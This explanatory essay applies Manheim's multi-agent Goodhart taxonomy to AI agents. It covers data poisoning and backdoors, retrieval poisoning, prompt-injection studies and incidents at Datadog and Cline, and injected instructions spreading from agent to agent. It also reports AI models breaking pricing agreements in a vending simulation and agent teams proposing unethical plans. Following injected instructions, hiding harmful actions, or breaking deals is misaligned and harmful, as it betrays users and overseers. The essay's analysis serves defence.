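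A few weeks later, Claude Opus 5 competed with GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, and the models exploited each other's agreements. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. It broke 11 agreements, according to Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation*. Customers in the Arena almost always buy the cheapest drink, so a rival that kept to the agreed price lost customers to the machine that undercut it.

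## Input spoofing and filtering: false and missing evidence

In input spoofing, an opponent misleads a victim by giving it false evidence. For example, a vending agent that kept to the minimum price GPT-5.6 Sol had proposed was relying on a false promise. In input filtering, the opponent misleads the victim by hiding true evidence. Adversarial misalignment can occur without spoofing or filtering.

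Manheim defines this mode only in terms of the data a victim trains on. But his examples include market orders and customer reviews, which agents also read while they work, so the mode covers both training data and data read during use.

### Fake reviews and missing reviews

In Manheim's basic model, the victim receives public data D(xᵢ|t), a set of events xᵢ that reflect the state of the world at time t. The victim builds a model from this data and uses it to choose actions that bring a reward. The opponent cannot change the model or the reward, but it can generate some of the events. For example, a restaurant owner who writes forty glowing reviews of their own restaurant is generating events that mislead visitors who sort by rating.

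Suppose a restaurant's first ten diners give honest ratings of 5, 5, 5, 4, 4, 3, 2, 2, 1 and 1, an average of 3.2. Ten fake five-star reviews would raise the average to 4.1. The owner could instead offer the four unhappiest diners a refund if they post nothing. The six remaining reviews, all honest, would average 4.33. The owner would need 17 fake five-star reviews to reach the same average with fakes alone.

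In general, if p(x) is the chance that a diner with an opinion of x posts it, filtering raises the average by

Cov(x, p) / E[p]

In the example this is 0.68 / 0.6, or 1.13. The number of diners doesn't appear in the formula, so collecting more reviews doesn't help while the owner keeps paying unhappy diners to stay quiet.

Checking each review doesn't help either. The site can confirm that every reviewer exists, ate there and meant what they wrote, and the average will still be wrong because of which reviews are missing. If a visitor learns that ten people ate there, she knows that four ratings are missing. Each would be between 1 and 5, so the true average is between 3.0 and 4.6. She would learn more by asking a few diners picked at random.

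Manheim points out that filtering can work even where nobody can produce false data. A site that accepts reviews only from people with a receipt makes fake reviews much harder to post, but does nothing about the refunds. His financial example of filtering is the dark pool, a private venue where traders can make deals they don't want other agents to see.

In active spoofing, the victim chooses which data to collect, and the opponent plants material where the victim is likely to look. Such a victim tends to look where it knows least, and a few false items have the most influence there. Ten fake five-star reviews raise the average rating of a restaurant with a thousand honest reviews from 3.2 to 3.22, but they give a restaurant with no other reviews an average of 5. Manheim's examples include honeypots, which are decoys made to look attractive, and Sybil attacks, in which one party poses as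 many.

He also cites comments on Eisen's blog suggesting that shoppers could get discounts from badly built pricing programs. If bordeebook's program had followed a fake listing at $20, it would have priced its copy of the fly book at $25.41.

### Orders that nobody means to fill

Trading programs often treat a large number of buy orders as a sign of demand. A trader can exploit this by placing buy orders and cancelling them before anyone accepts them, which is illegal in the United States.

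The best-documented case involves programs on both sides. According to the federal appeal ruling *USA v. Michael Coscia* (Seventh Circuit, 2017), the trader Coscia commissioned software that placed a small order on one side of the market and large ones on the other. In one round of copper trading, it offered to sell five contracts slightly above the market price, then placed large buy orders at rising prices just below that offer. Once the five contracts had sold, it reversed the process, offering to buy five at a lower price and placing orders to sell 184, which pushed the price back down.

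The round took about two-thirds of a second, and the software repeated it tens of thousands of times over roughly ten weeks in 2011, making $1.4 million. Its designer testified that Coscia had asked for something "like a decoy", which the designer took to mean getting "a reaction from the other algorithms". One trading firm reported losing $480 in 400 milliseconds, and a second firm reported losing $10,000 in an hour.

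Coscia argued that his orders were real, since others could have traded on them. A single order could hardly have disproved this, but the pattern across his orders was evidence against it. On one exchange, about 52% of his small orders went through, compared with 0.5% of his 24,814 large ones. His software was also designed to cancel the large orders if they began to fill. A jury convicted him, and he received a three-year prison sentence.

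An exchange can compare one trader's orders in this way because it knows who placed them. The programs that reacted to Coscia's orders lacked that information and had to decide within a fraction of a second. Even an exchange would find filtering harder to detect, because hiding evidence leaves no suspicious orders to count.

Prosecutions have not ended the practice. JPMorgan agreed to pay $920.2 million in a settlement over hundreds of thousands of such orders (CFTC, 2020). In June 2026 the US securities regulator accused a California day trader of manipulating the prices of more than 150 securities (SEC, 2026). He pleaded guilty in a parallel criminal case, which, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, involved more than 3,000 instances of spoofing. His targets were thinly traded, so each fake order made up a larger share of the visible supply or demand and mattered more.

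### Poisoned training data

False evidence can have wider and longer-lasting effects in an AI model's training data than in the material that a finished agent reads. Poisoned training data changes the model itself, so it can affect every copy and every user. It can also create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular cue, so ordinary tests may miss it. A false web page affects only the answers that draw on it, and only as long as the agent keeps finding it.

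Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of poisoned documents mattered far more than their share of the training data. They trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, with more training data for the larger models. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to make models of every size produce gibberish in response to a cue, while 100 were not. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data. Their share may have mattered less because larger models learn from fewer examples.

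Gibberish is easy to measure and fairly harmless, so the figure of 250 may not apply to more dangerous behaviour. In smaller experiments with a different backdoor, Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor. But Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found that a harmful backdoor planted through 0.1% of the initial training data survived all the later clean training, and persisted more strongly in larger models.

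Planted text must first reach the training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) simulated this step in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* and estimated that about 0.13% of the web pages developers collect could carry an outsider's text through the developers' filters. This is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in one large training set.

Graf and colleagues also trained models on text that favoured one company over a competitor. After further training on clean data, the smallest model kept about 40% of the resulting bias, while a model about eleven times larger kept less than 15%. Hu's larger models, by contrast, kept more of what they had learned from the poisoned data. Graf's study planted a general preference and Hu's planted a behaviour tied to a cue, so whether larger models are more vulnerable may depend on what is planted.

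### When clean data strengthens the poison

Souly's results suggest that adding clean data does little to protect a model. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that it can make things worse. They told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words. A second copy of the model, trained on these lists alone, never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 similar lists to the training data, written for other users without the German instruction, the copy answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

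An everyday case illustrates Clarke and colleagues' explanation. If every bad dinner someone has had was fish on a Monday, she cannot tell whether the fish or the day was the cause. A few good fish dinners on other days would make her suspect Mondays. Similarly, the 5,000 lists do not separate the task of writing numbers from the name Michael, but the clean lists show that the name makes the difference.

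They express this in a simple regression model, in which the student picks up a fraction L of the hidden behaviour:

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c))

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q is their similarity, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c describe how hard it is for training to link the behaviour to the task and to the name, respectively. With a = 50, c = 1,500 and 5,000 poisoned examples, L is about 3% without clean data and 76% with 100,000 closely matching clean examples. If the clean examples are unrelated (q = 0), L stays at about 3%. The constants are illustrative, so the closeness of 76% to the observed 72% is not evidence for the model. The model also doesn't explain why enough poisoned examples sometimes work without clean data.

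The effect also occurred with harmful behaviour. A model trained only on examples of reward hacking, with a prompt that asked for reward hacking, gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of unrelated questions under the same prompt. The rate rose to 15.7% when the examples made up a fifth of the training data and the rest was clean. Under an ordinary prompt, the rate stayed near the untrained model's level.

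A developer who tests a suspicious batch of data by itself could therefore find almost nothing wrong, then create a backdoor by mixing it with good data. As with the missing reviews, the problem lies in the collection as a whole, so inspecting one part is not enough. The evidence comes mainly from fine-tuning two small language models, and Clarke and colleagues have not tested larger models or initial training.

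### False pages for agents that search

Clean material helps more when an agent looks things up, because the agent can compare sources as it reads. Still, *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey, cites an experiment in which five false documents per question led a system to the attacker's answer more than 90% of the time. But *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) points out that clean documents retrieved alongside the false ones may dilute or override them.

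The same paper tests a program for detecting planted material. When the system retrieved ten documents instead of five, the program's detection rate rose from 88% to 99%, but its false-alarm rate rose from 13% to 58%.

Honest documents can dilute false ones only where honest documents exist. In *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), GDI, which studies disinformation, examined topics with little or no mainstream coverage. A model that searches the web on these topics may find only sites created or tailored to spread disinformation, which closely resembles active spoofing. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of their answers on these topics. GDI chose the topics for their lack of coverage, so the figure does not apply to ordinary questions.

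A study by the think tank Demos, reported in InternetUA's *ШІ відтворює російські фейки* (2026), found a lower rate in 3,000 answers from five models about claims by a Russian propaganda organisation. About one answer in six supported or amplified the claims, another 31% used them without mentioning their origin, and 52% rebutted them. The difference from GDI's result may partly reflect how much reliable coverage the models could find, though the studies used different claims and counted answers differently.

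Propaganda written for people can also mislead a chatbot, so these rates do not show whether anyone wrote the false pages for AI systems. In early 2025 the American Sunlight Project warned that Pravda, a network of about 150 pro-Kremlin sites, appeared to target chatbots more than people, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). The project inferred this from how the network behaved.

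Stronger evidence of intent comes from 73 internal documents that Bloomberg obtained from the Social Design Agency, a Russian company under Western sanctions. InternetUA's *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026) reports that the documents describe plans for Wikipedia-like sites meant to influence search engines and chatbots. At least three such sites went online before their hosting provider blocked them. One plan for Germany called for about 200,000 pages. The documents don't show that the agency changed any model's answers.

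Some propaganda has probably reached training data as well. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) presents early evidence, including an article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. DFRLab looked for the article in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers train on, and in what a model had learned. Deleting the original article would not remove what a model had already learned from it.

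### One liar and one witness

An agent that knows some of its sources may be false still has to decide how much to trust each one. Anthropic tested this with an agent that made 10 to 15 decisions about a world it could not see, such as which of two routes to take. Four scripted informants reported on different but overlapping parts of that world, and one of them lied at a fixed rate about things that mattered. Nobody warned the agent that an informant might be unreliable. As Anthropic raised the rate of lying, route-decision accuracy stayed near 0.85 with Mythos 5 but fell to 0.62 with the Sonnet models.

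The agent could identify the lying informant because the informants' reports overlapped. If one informant calls a road slow and two others call it fast, the first is probably wrong, and after a few such cases the agent can ignore that informant. An informant who only left out inconvenient facts would not contradict the others, so this tests resistance to spoofing, not to filtering.

Anthropic's other experiment involved missing evidence but no opponent. Groups of four agents had to choose between two options, for example in hiring or buying property. The facts known to all four favoured the worse option, while individual agents held other facts that should have changed the decision. Suppose all four know that flat A is bigger and cheaper than flat B, but only one knows that the city plans to demolish A's building. To choose B, the group needs that agent to realise its information is decisive,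 and the others to believe it.

Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly in about 85% of 400 trials. Groups using the other models chose correctly in only 17–36%, although a single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. These groups did worse than the 50% expected from random guessing because discussing the shared facts led them to the wrong option.

The experiments reward opposite responses to a lone dissenter. The agent choosing a route should distrust the one informant who contradicts the rest, while the group choosing a flat should listen to the one member who objects. Suppose an agent believes every lone dissenter with the same probability t, and a share s of dissenters are right. It then reaches the right conclusion with probability

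s × t + (1 − s) × (1 − t)

If half the dissenters are right, the result is 50% whatever the value of t. If 80% are right, the agent does best by believing all of them, including every liar. Changing t only trades one kind of error for the other, so to do better the agent has to tell which dissenters are right.

It helps to check whether the dissenter contradicts something the others have seen for themselves or adds something they could not have known. The lying informant contradicted the others about the same road, whereas the news of the demolition did not conflict with anything the other three knew about flat A. But an opponent could invent a demolition too, and the others could not check it from their own knowledge. False pages exploit the same weakness on topics nobody else covers.

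Mythos 5 did well in both experiments, so greater scepticism towards liars does not have to come at the expense of honest dissenters. Anthropic nevertheless doubts that better judgement by individual agents will be enough. People also rely on institutions that weigh sources by their record and interests. A court, for example, gives less weight to a witness who stands to gain, but still protects a lone witness. Agents mostly lack such institutions, and if one lies about a demolition today, the group may not remember the lie when they meet again tomorrow.

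## Goal co-option: taking over another agent's goal, data or output

Manheim defines goal co-option by access, meaning that the opponent controls something the agent runs on or relies on. This differs from deception, in which an agent that believes a false story, such as one about a demolition, still forms its own judgement and acts on it. Manheim notes that an insecure computer is a tempting target because breaking into it may take much less effort than fooling the agent that runs on it.

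Suppose the visitor who wants a good dinner now lets an app find the highest-rated restaurant and book a table. The owner of a bad restaurant around the corner could get into her phone and change the app's setting from "highest rated" to "nearest". He could instead alter the booking request after the app sends it, or break into the review site's database and change the stored ratings. She gets a bad dinner in all three cases, but the evidence is in a different place each time.

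### A changed objective

Manheim's first variant is external reward function modification, in which the opponent replaces the victim's objective. The victim would struggle to notice, because it judges its actions by the new objective and they score well. The app would report that it had found the nearest restaurant, as its settings required. Anyone with a clean copy of the original settings can find the change by comparing them with the current ones.

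Manheim warns that a slight change to a system's goal may have no obvious effect until the system is deployed. Suppose a delivery company's routing program earns one point per parcel and loses 500 points per accident. A riskier route would deliver ten more parcels a day but cause an extra accident every twenty days. Those accidents would cost 25 points a day on average, so the program avoids that route. If an opponent deletes one zero from the penalty, the accidents cost only 2.5 points a day and the program switches to the riskier route. A one-day test would show ten more parcels and, nineteen times out of twenty, no extra accident.

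A deployed language-model agent's closest equivalent to a reward function is usually its written instructions. In July 2025 an intruder added malicious code to Amazon Q Developer, an AI coding assistant. AWS (2025), Amazon's cloud division, says the code went out automatically in a release but failed to run because of a syntax error. The intruder made that error, and no Amazon defence stopped the code from running. According to TechRepublic's *Hacker Exposes Amazon Q Security Flaws Using Covert Code*, the intruder had planted a prompt, reportedly as a warning about Amazon's security. The code was publicly available for almost a week before Amazon acknowledged the problem.

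### Intercepted output

In output interception, the victim makes the right choice, but the opponent changes the output after the victim sends it. For example, a booking app's own records would show a booking at the best restaurant in town. To detect the change, someone would have to compare what the app sent with what the restaurant received.

This variant fits poorly with Manheim's view that all five modes come from incomplete models of other agents. Knowing that its messages were unsafe would have helped the app, but its choice of restaurant was already right, and optimising less would not have changed the outcome. The case meets his definition only because the link between the victim's action and the result has changed.

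Many coding agents reach their language model through a router, a service that forwards requests to one or more providers, and this exposes them to interception. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains that the router handles the whole exchange in plain text. If it alters a tool call, such as the model's request to run a command, the agent carries out the altered version with the developer's authority. The results go back through the same router, which could alter them too, so the change might stay hidden from the model. The paper proposes putting routers on sealed hardware that can prove which software it is running.

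Of 428 commercially available routers that Liu and colleagues examined, nine inserted malicious tool calls and 18 abused credentials that passed through them, according to *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026). Copying a credential requires only reading the traffic. Manheim does not count pure observation as an attack, but he notes that it helps an opponent with the other failure modes. For example, a restaurant owner who reads the app's settings learns which metric to exploit without changing anything.

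### Altered data and labels

In the third variant, the opponent changes the data the victim receives, or the stored labels and scoring rules it learns from. Manheim's example is label flipping against support vector machines, programs that learn to draw a boundary between two classes of examples. *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination* (2022) defines the attacker's problem as changing at most L labels in the training data so that the trained program makes as many errors as possible.

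The damage depends heavily on which labels the attacker changes. Suppose a program learns to sort apples from 100 examples with colour scores from 1 to 100, where apples scoring above 50 are ripe. The program chooses the cut-off that makes the fewest mistakes on the examples. If an attacker flips ten labels at random, the cut-off stays at or very near 50. If the attacker instead relabels the apples from 51 to 60 as unripe, the cut-off moves to 60 and the program rejects a fifth of the ripe apples.

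The chosen flips do more harm than the random ones, yet they leave no examples that contradict the program's rule, while the random flips leave about ten. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) points out that label flipping doesn't change the examples themselves, so the victim won't see any strange-looking items. The same survey cites work showing that well-chosen flips can succeed even against learners trained to be robust. However, someone who rechecked ten of the hundred apples at random would still have a 67% chance of finding at least one wrong label.

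### The boundary with the other adversarial modes

Fake reviews can mislead the app as badly as altered ratings, but the owner can post them by using the site as any customer can, whereas editing the database means taking control of part of the site.

Manheim's 2018 forum post, *(Some?) Possible Multi-Agent Goodhart Interactions*, separated goal co-option from adversarial misalignment less sharply than the 2019 article does. Its definition of co-option included exploiting quirks in a goal function and manipulating variables missing from the victim's model. The second criterion would have covered much of the rest of the list. For example, groups that fish in different regions each change a total that the others' models leave out. The 2019 article limits co-option to cases in which the opponent controls something the victim needs. That definition excludes the consultant who submitted polished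 proposals, because she never touched the manager's criteria, but it would include her if she had edited his scoring sheet.

One way to tell the cases apart is to imagine restoring everything the victim runs on and relies on from a clean copy. This would undo the edits to the scoring sheet or the database, but it wouldn't fix the problem of the polished proposals or the fake reviews, because the consultant exploited the manager's original criteria and the site accepted the reviews through its normal process.

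### When data become instructions

Language-model agents blur this boundary because they receive instructions and data in the same text. In a prompt injection, the agent treats material it was only supposed to read as an instruction. For example, if a recruiter's system asks a model to score a CV, and the CV contains instructions addressed to the model, the model may follow them.

Databases used to have a similar weakness, known as SQL injection. Programmers can fix it by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never treats the data as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models allow no such fix, because a model only predicts the next token from all the text so far and has no built-in distinction between instructions and data. He calls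 the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a program that outsiders can trick into using its privileges on their behalf. He thinks developers may never be able to prevent prompt injection completely.

When an applicant puts an instruction to a recruitment agent in a CV, the attack is input spoofing in terms of access, because the applicant controls only the CV. Its effect, however, is to change the agent's objective. A false degree on a CV makes the agent believe something untrue about one applicant, whereas an injected instruction could make it send out everyone else's files. The difference in access still matters for defence, because a company can lock its database but its recruitment system has to accept CVs from strangers.

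### How often injection succeeds

In late 2025 the security company Gray Swan ran a public competition in which 464 people tried to hijack agents built on 13 models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 8,648 successes in about 272,000 attempts, or 3.2%. The rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and then gave the user a final answer that showed no sign of it. Competitors knew more than real attackers usually do, because they could see the agent's conversation and knew which action to aim for. Dziemian and colleagues therefore regard the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, though some real attackers can adapt over several turns.

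Newer models seem to do better, although different tests are hard to compare. Gray Swan repeated the competition several times up to August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had achieved the best result yet on a Gray Swan benchmark. In OpenAI's August tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, about 0.05% of direct attacks by a user succeeded, compared with 3.77% of attacks hidden in material that the agent read, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. OpenAI calls GPT-6 Astra, the successor to GPT-5.6 Sol, "significantly more robust".

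A low success rate per attack may offer little protection, because attackers can try again. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's figures showing that, when Claude Opus 4.6 operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time. At least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time, or 57.1% with the safeguards. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, the chance of at least one success would have reached 86% after ten attempts. Attacks must therefore succeed quickly in some test cases and almost never in others. In a tightly limited coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded against the same model, so an agent's working conditions can matter as much as the model.

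### Defences against injection

Many defences look strong only because the tests use fixed attacks. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested ten defences, five of which kept the success rate of fixed attacks near zero for an agent built on GPT-4o-mini. Attacks that adapted to the defence got past all of the five except Progent, which restricts what the agent's tools may do.

Training against varied attacks can also help. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, trained models on attacks from a simulated opponent rewarded for diversity. Six adaptive attacks then succeeded an average of 2.92% of the time against one model and 3.75% against another, and none exceeded 10%.

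Developers of multi-agent systems can also check what passes between the agents. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) tested 14 routes of attack on a six-agent system, where four changes to the architecture cut the success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%. Because some attacks still succeed, David C recommends limiting the damage as well. He endorses the rule that a model should have no more privileges than the person whose text it is processing. An agent reading email from strangers would then have no access to powerful tools. This makes the agent less useful, since people often want an assistant to act on the messages it reads.

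### Spread from agent to agent

One agent's output is often another's input, so an injected instruction can spread from agent to agent. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* credits Lee and Tiwari with first showing, in 2024, that malicious prompts can copy themselves between connected agents like a computer virus. Cohen and colleagues described self-propagating worms in the same year. *Prompt Injection 2.0* (2025) explains that such prompts spread because agents usually trust the ordinary messages they receive from other agents when sharing work.

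*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) measured this kind of spread through material that AI assistants share. Depending on the model, the attack reached at least one assistant in 78–100% of runs. It eventually reached 90–100% of assistants built on GPT-OSS-120B or DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and 60–80% of those built on GPT-5.6 Luna. Assistants often kept the planted goal but reworded the instruction telling them to pass it on, so the goal spread further than the complete attack.

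Each agent infected early on infected between 1.3 and 2.1 others on average. If this number is R, an outbreak dies out once a defence blocks more than

1 − 1/R

of the transmissions, which is 23% at the lower figure and 52% at the higher one. A filter that caught 60% of injections could therefore stop an epidemic, though it would be poor protection against theft, where one success may be enough. Spread was also very uneven. Just over half of the infected agents infected nobody, while the top fifth caused 69% of transmissions. The three largest spreaders were each the most widely read agent in their run, so it would make sense to check what such agents publish first.

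Other results are more reassuring. In *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (2026), a small study, attempts to extract a secret from agents in a group chat mostly failed. One agent revealed it, but the other two did not repeat it. A request for a secret is easier to notice than an instruction in a shared work document, which can look like part of the job, and this may explain some of the difference. The study by Papadopoulos and colleagues, which found spread easy to mitigate, is also reassuring. But Anderson cites work by Weckbecker and colleagues on spread through subliminal associations, which would be much harder to filter.

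### Two incidents in 2026

On 27 February 2026, an account that described itself as an AI agent tried to take over another AI agent at the software company Datadog. Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper describe in *When an AI agent came knocking* how the account filed two software reports containing instructions for the Claude-based agent that sorted such reports. Claude recognised both as manipulation and kept sorting. About two hours earlier, the same account had broken into another Datadog project through an ordinary programming flaw. It was able to run commands and add a harmless change on a separate branch, but access limits kept it from reaching the main code or sensitive credentials.

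Pillar Security, a firm that studied the same campaign, found that the account had also replaced the instruction file of another project's AI code reviewer. In this attempt at Manheim's first variant, one AI agent targeted another. The reviewer, which also ran on Claude, refused the new instructions within 82 seconds. Pillar believes that a person guided the overall strategy.

The second incident had a worse outcome. Cline, which makes a coding agent, had set up an AI agent that read reports from any user of the code-sharing site GitHub and could run commands. According to Cline's *Post-mortem*, a researcher warned the company on 1 January that an attacker could use prompt injection against this agent to reach its publishing credentials. Cline removed the agent on 9 February, after the researcher went public, but deleted the wrong credential and left the exposed one active. On 17 February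 somebody used it to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's software. For about eight hours, that version installed an extra program, itself legitimate, on users' machines. The post-mortem explains how an outsider could have obtained the credential through the agent, but does not establish that this happened.

### The computer-security objection

Access limits contained the damage at Datadog, while a credential that still worked allowed it at Cline. Goal co-option, at least in the three variants Manheim described, is therefore mostly an ordinary computer security problem. Permissions, backups and records at both ends of a connection protect a setting, a database or a booking request whether or not an AI system uses them. The confused deputy is also an old problem. Cline wrote of its case that the individual techniques "aren't new, but the combination is".

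However, the hijacked component is now an agent. Unlike a corrupted database, which only returns wrong answers, it can plan steps towards its new goal and use any tool it has. It may also give its user a normal-looking report, which attacks in Gray Swan's competition usually needed to succeed. Filters for known malicious text are less effective when each agent rewords an instruction before passing it on.

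A hijacked agent can also give orders to other agents. *I'll Just Call You* (Lisichkin, 2026) demonstrated this in the repository for Google's Agent Development Kit, a toolkit for building agents. One agent read messages from the public, while a second had wider powers and took orders only from trusted people. The first agent worked under a trusted person's credentials, so an outsider who influenced it could use it to give orders to the second. According to the news site SecurityLab, the resulting record could make it look as though a person had asked for a review and Google's Gemini had approved the code.

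Google fixed the weakness and pointed out that a person would still have had to accept the malicious change. Pillar, where Lisichkin works, says giving the first agent its own account would have prevented most of the attack. This conventional remedy depends on someone realising that the agent needs a separate identity. A system that checks only which account an order came from would not have flagged the attack, because the account was genuine.

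## Whether aligning each agent is enough

Goal co-option, adversarial misalignment and input spoofing all require an opponent, which in goal co-option is someone who wants to take over the victim. Accidental steering and coordination failure can happen even when every agent means well. Aligning every agent might therefore seem to leave only these last two modes.

Whether aligning each agent is enough depends on whom each agent is aligned with. An agent is individually aligned if it behaves as its developer or user intends when tested alone. Suppose the owner of a bad restaurant asks his AI agent to write forty glowing reviews of it, and the agent does. The agent is aligned with the owner, but it is an opponent of every visitor who relies on the reviews. Agents that each serve a different user can therefore fail in all five ways. AI opponents disappear only if the agents share one goal or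 if developers train them not to harm outsiders. Even then, people could still be opponents, as the owner would be if he wrote the reviews himself.

Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, similarly distinguish agents that share a goal from agents that each pursue their own. A planner, an executor and a reviewer building one program have different jobs but no separate objectives. Traders may all seek profit, but each seeks its own at the others' expense. A shared goal removes that conflict, but the agents can still lack information about each other.

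### Losses when each agent serves its own user

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) studies people who each hand their decisions to an agent that interacts with the other people's agents. In its example, two self-driving cars can take a motorway or a beach road. The motorway is worth 6 to each car and the beach road 2. If both cars take the same road, congestion reduces its value to each car by 3 on the motorway or 2 on the beach road.

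Suppose each car's goals exactly match its passengers' goals. The motorway is the better choice whatever the other car does, since it gives 3 instead of 2 if the other car also takes it and 6 instead of 0 if the other car doesn't. Both cars therefore take the motorway and get 3 each. If one had taken the beach road, the average would have been 4.

Sourbut and colleagues prove a limit on how much people can lose in this way. If every agent measures payoffs on the same scale as its user, and all users count equally, the limit simplifies to

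loss ≤ A + (w₀ − w_ε) + (1 − C)(w* − w₀)

The loss is the gap between the users' best possible average payoff, w*, and the average payoff they got. A measures how far the agents' goals differ from their users' goals, and is zero when they match. w₀ is the lowest average payoff in any Nash equilibrium, and w_ε is the lowest when the agents also make mistakes. C, which ranges from 0 to 1, measures how much of the gap between w₀ and w* the agents recover by cooperating.

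For the cars, A is zero and there are no mistakes, so only the last term remains. With w* = 4, w₀ = 3 and C = 0, the limit is 1, which equals the passengers' loss. Each passenger would prefer a payoff of 6, but cooperation could not give both of them an empty motorway. Sourbut and colleagues attribute the further gap of 2, between 4 and 6, to collective alignment, meaning how similar the agents' preferences are.

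The loss from poor cooperation can be much larger. In a simple example, two agents can each yield or push. If both yield, each gets 99, and if both push, each gets 1. If only one pushes, it gets 100 and the other gets 0. Pushing is one point better whatever the other agent does, so two perfectly aligned agents that never make a mistake each get 1 instead of 99. Sourbut and colleagues prove that the loss can be arbitrarily close to the whole range of possible payoffs. This can happen even when the agents' preferences are almost identical, if they have enough actions to choose from.

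These proofs show what can happen in specially built games. In random games with about ten outcomes, the users' welfare rose with each of the four properties that Sourbut and colleagues measure: individual alignment, individual capability, group alignment and group capability. Alignment mattered more than capability, probably because coordinating is easy in such small games.

Even an agent that ranks every outcome as its user does can misjudge how strongly the user prefers one outcome to another. If one passenger is on the way to hospital and the other is mildly impatient, two cars that treat both passengers' preferences as equally strong may cooperate perfectly and still send the wrong passenger along the beach road.

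### Organisations of agents with one task

Agents that share a task have no such conflict between users. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model that behaves well alone also behaves well in a team, in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*. In each organisation they tested, agents built on the same model had different roles and worked towards one goal.

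The 12 tasks are designed so that less ethical solutions can be better for business. Ten ask for a consultancy proposal, and each of these draws on a real US enforcement case, usually against a company. The other two ask for software. One program recommends news articles, in a setting where misinformation gets more views. The other decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, when treating a patient costs eight times as much as discharging one.

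In one consultancy task, a bank wants 25% more profit from lending and says its most profitable customers include poorer households and minorities who keep extending their loans. In a published example, a single agent refused to target these customers and proposed fairer products instead. Its proposal scored 7 for ethics and 2 for business, on scales from 1 to 7. An organisation of agents proposed targeting areas with household incomes below $45,000 and keeping records to defend the practice to regulators. That proposal scored 2.5 for ethics and 5.5 for business.

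The ethics score measures how well a proposal follows principles adapted from Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models. Across the ten consultancy tasks, single agents built on Claude Opus 4.1 scored 2.92 points higher than organisations built on the same model. Part of this gap came from refusals, which usually get top marks for ethics and were more common among single agents. With all refusals removed, the gap was still 2.27 points.

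The AI models that graded the proposals might simply reward cautious language, so Shen and colleagues asked people to rate 74 of the proposals without knowing whether a single agent or an organisation had written them. The raters had to judge what would happen if a company carried out each proposal, whatever its wording. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave single agents an average of 0.72 and organisations 0.38, compared with 0.85 and 0.42 from the AI graders. Only one person rated each proposal, and the human and AI scores agreed only moderately, with a rank correlation of 0.57. These limitations hardly threaten the main result, because the gap between single agents and organisations is so large.

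### Why the organisations behaved worse

Shen and colleagues looked for causes in the transcripts. Agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, but agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections or web searches, did their tasks without considering ethics. A single agent, by contrast, always had the whole request. When an agent did object, other agents ignored its emails and later stopped writing to it, so the final proposal was less likely to reflect the objection.

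Attackers can exploit this narrow view. Anderson describes an espionage campaign, disclosed by Anthropic in November 2025, in which a hacking group had Claude break the operation into harmless-looking subtasks and then gave these to other copies of Claude.

The explanation is plausible, but Shen and colleagues did not test it directly. They did vary the size, structure, roles and connections of 90 consultancy organisations, and found that the gap did not depend strongly on any of these factors. If narrow roles were the main cause, organisations with more specialists should do clearly worse.

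Some of the bad results may also be ordinary mistakes. In one news task, an agent in an organisation wrote in the documentation that the system would minimise misinformation, but another agent's code put the articles most likely to be misinformation at the top. Neither agent saw the other's work. Of the organisation's 50 recommendations, 88% were misinformation, compared with 20% for a single agent. Putting the worst articles first would make sense in a list for human moderators, so the agents may have had different ideas of what the list was for. That would be a clash of conventions, like those between coding agents whose halves of a program don't fit together.

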